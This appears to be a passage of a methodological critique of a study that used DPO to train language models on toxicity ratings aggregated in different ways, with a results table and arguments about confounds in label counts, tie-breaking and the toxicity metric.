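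The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table gives the average reduction in toxicity across the seven models, compared with no DPO training. The label counts are inferred from the study's description of how each set was built.

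| Training data | Labels before forming DPO pairs | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Most common rating | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | roughly 260 | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But the full training set had about three times as many labels as the majority-vote set, and the unanimous set was tiny, so some of the differences may come from the amount of data.

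The number of labels can't explain everything, because averaging reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority voting did with the same number. But averaging also removes disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 become a 3, just as two ratings of 3 would. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, so the experiment gives little reason to think that preserving disagreement caused the improvement.

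Majority voting was also at a disadvantage because three raters using a five-point scale can easily give three different scores, and Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. It would then often amount to picking one rater's score at random, which may be why those two methods produced similar results. A fairer test would use more raters per response and give each method the same number of training pairs.

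A model can become less toxic without representing raters better. For example, a chatbot that refused every difficult request could have very low toxicity while serving many raters badly. Since men saw less toxicity in the responses than women did, a model that followed men's views more closely might score worse on this test. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, but this doesn't show how well the models served each group of raters. The researchers also turned off random sampling, so each model gave a single answer to each prompt, and the test could not detect whether a model had learned the full spread of opinion.
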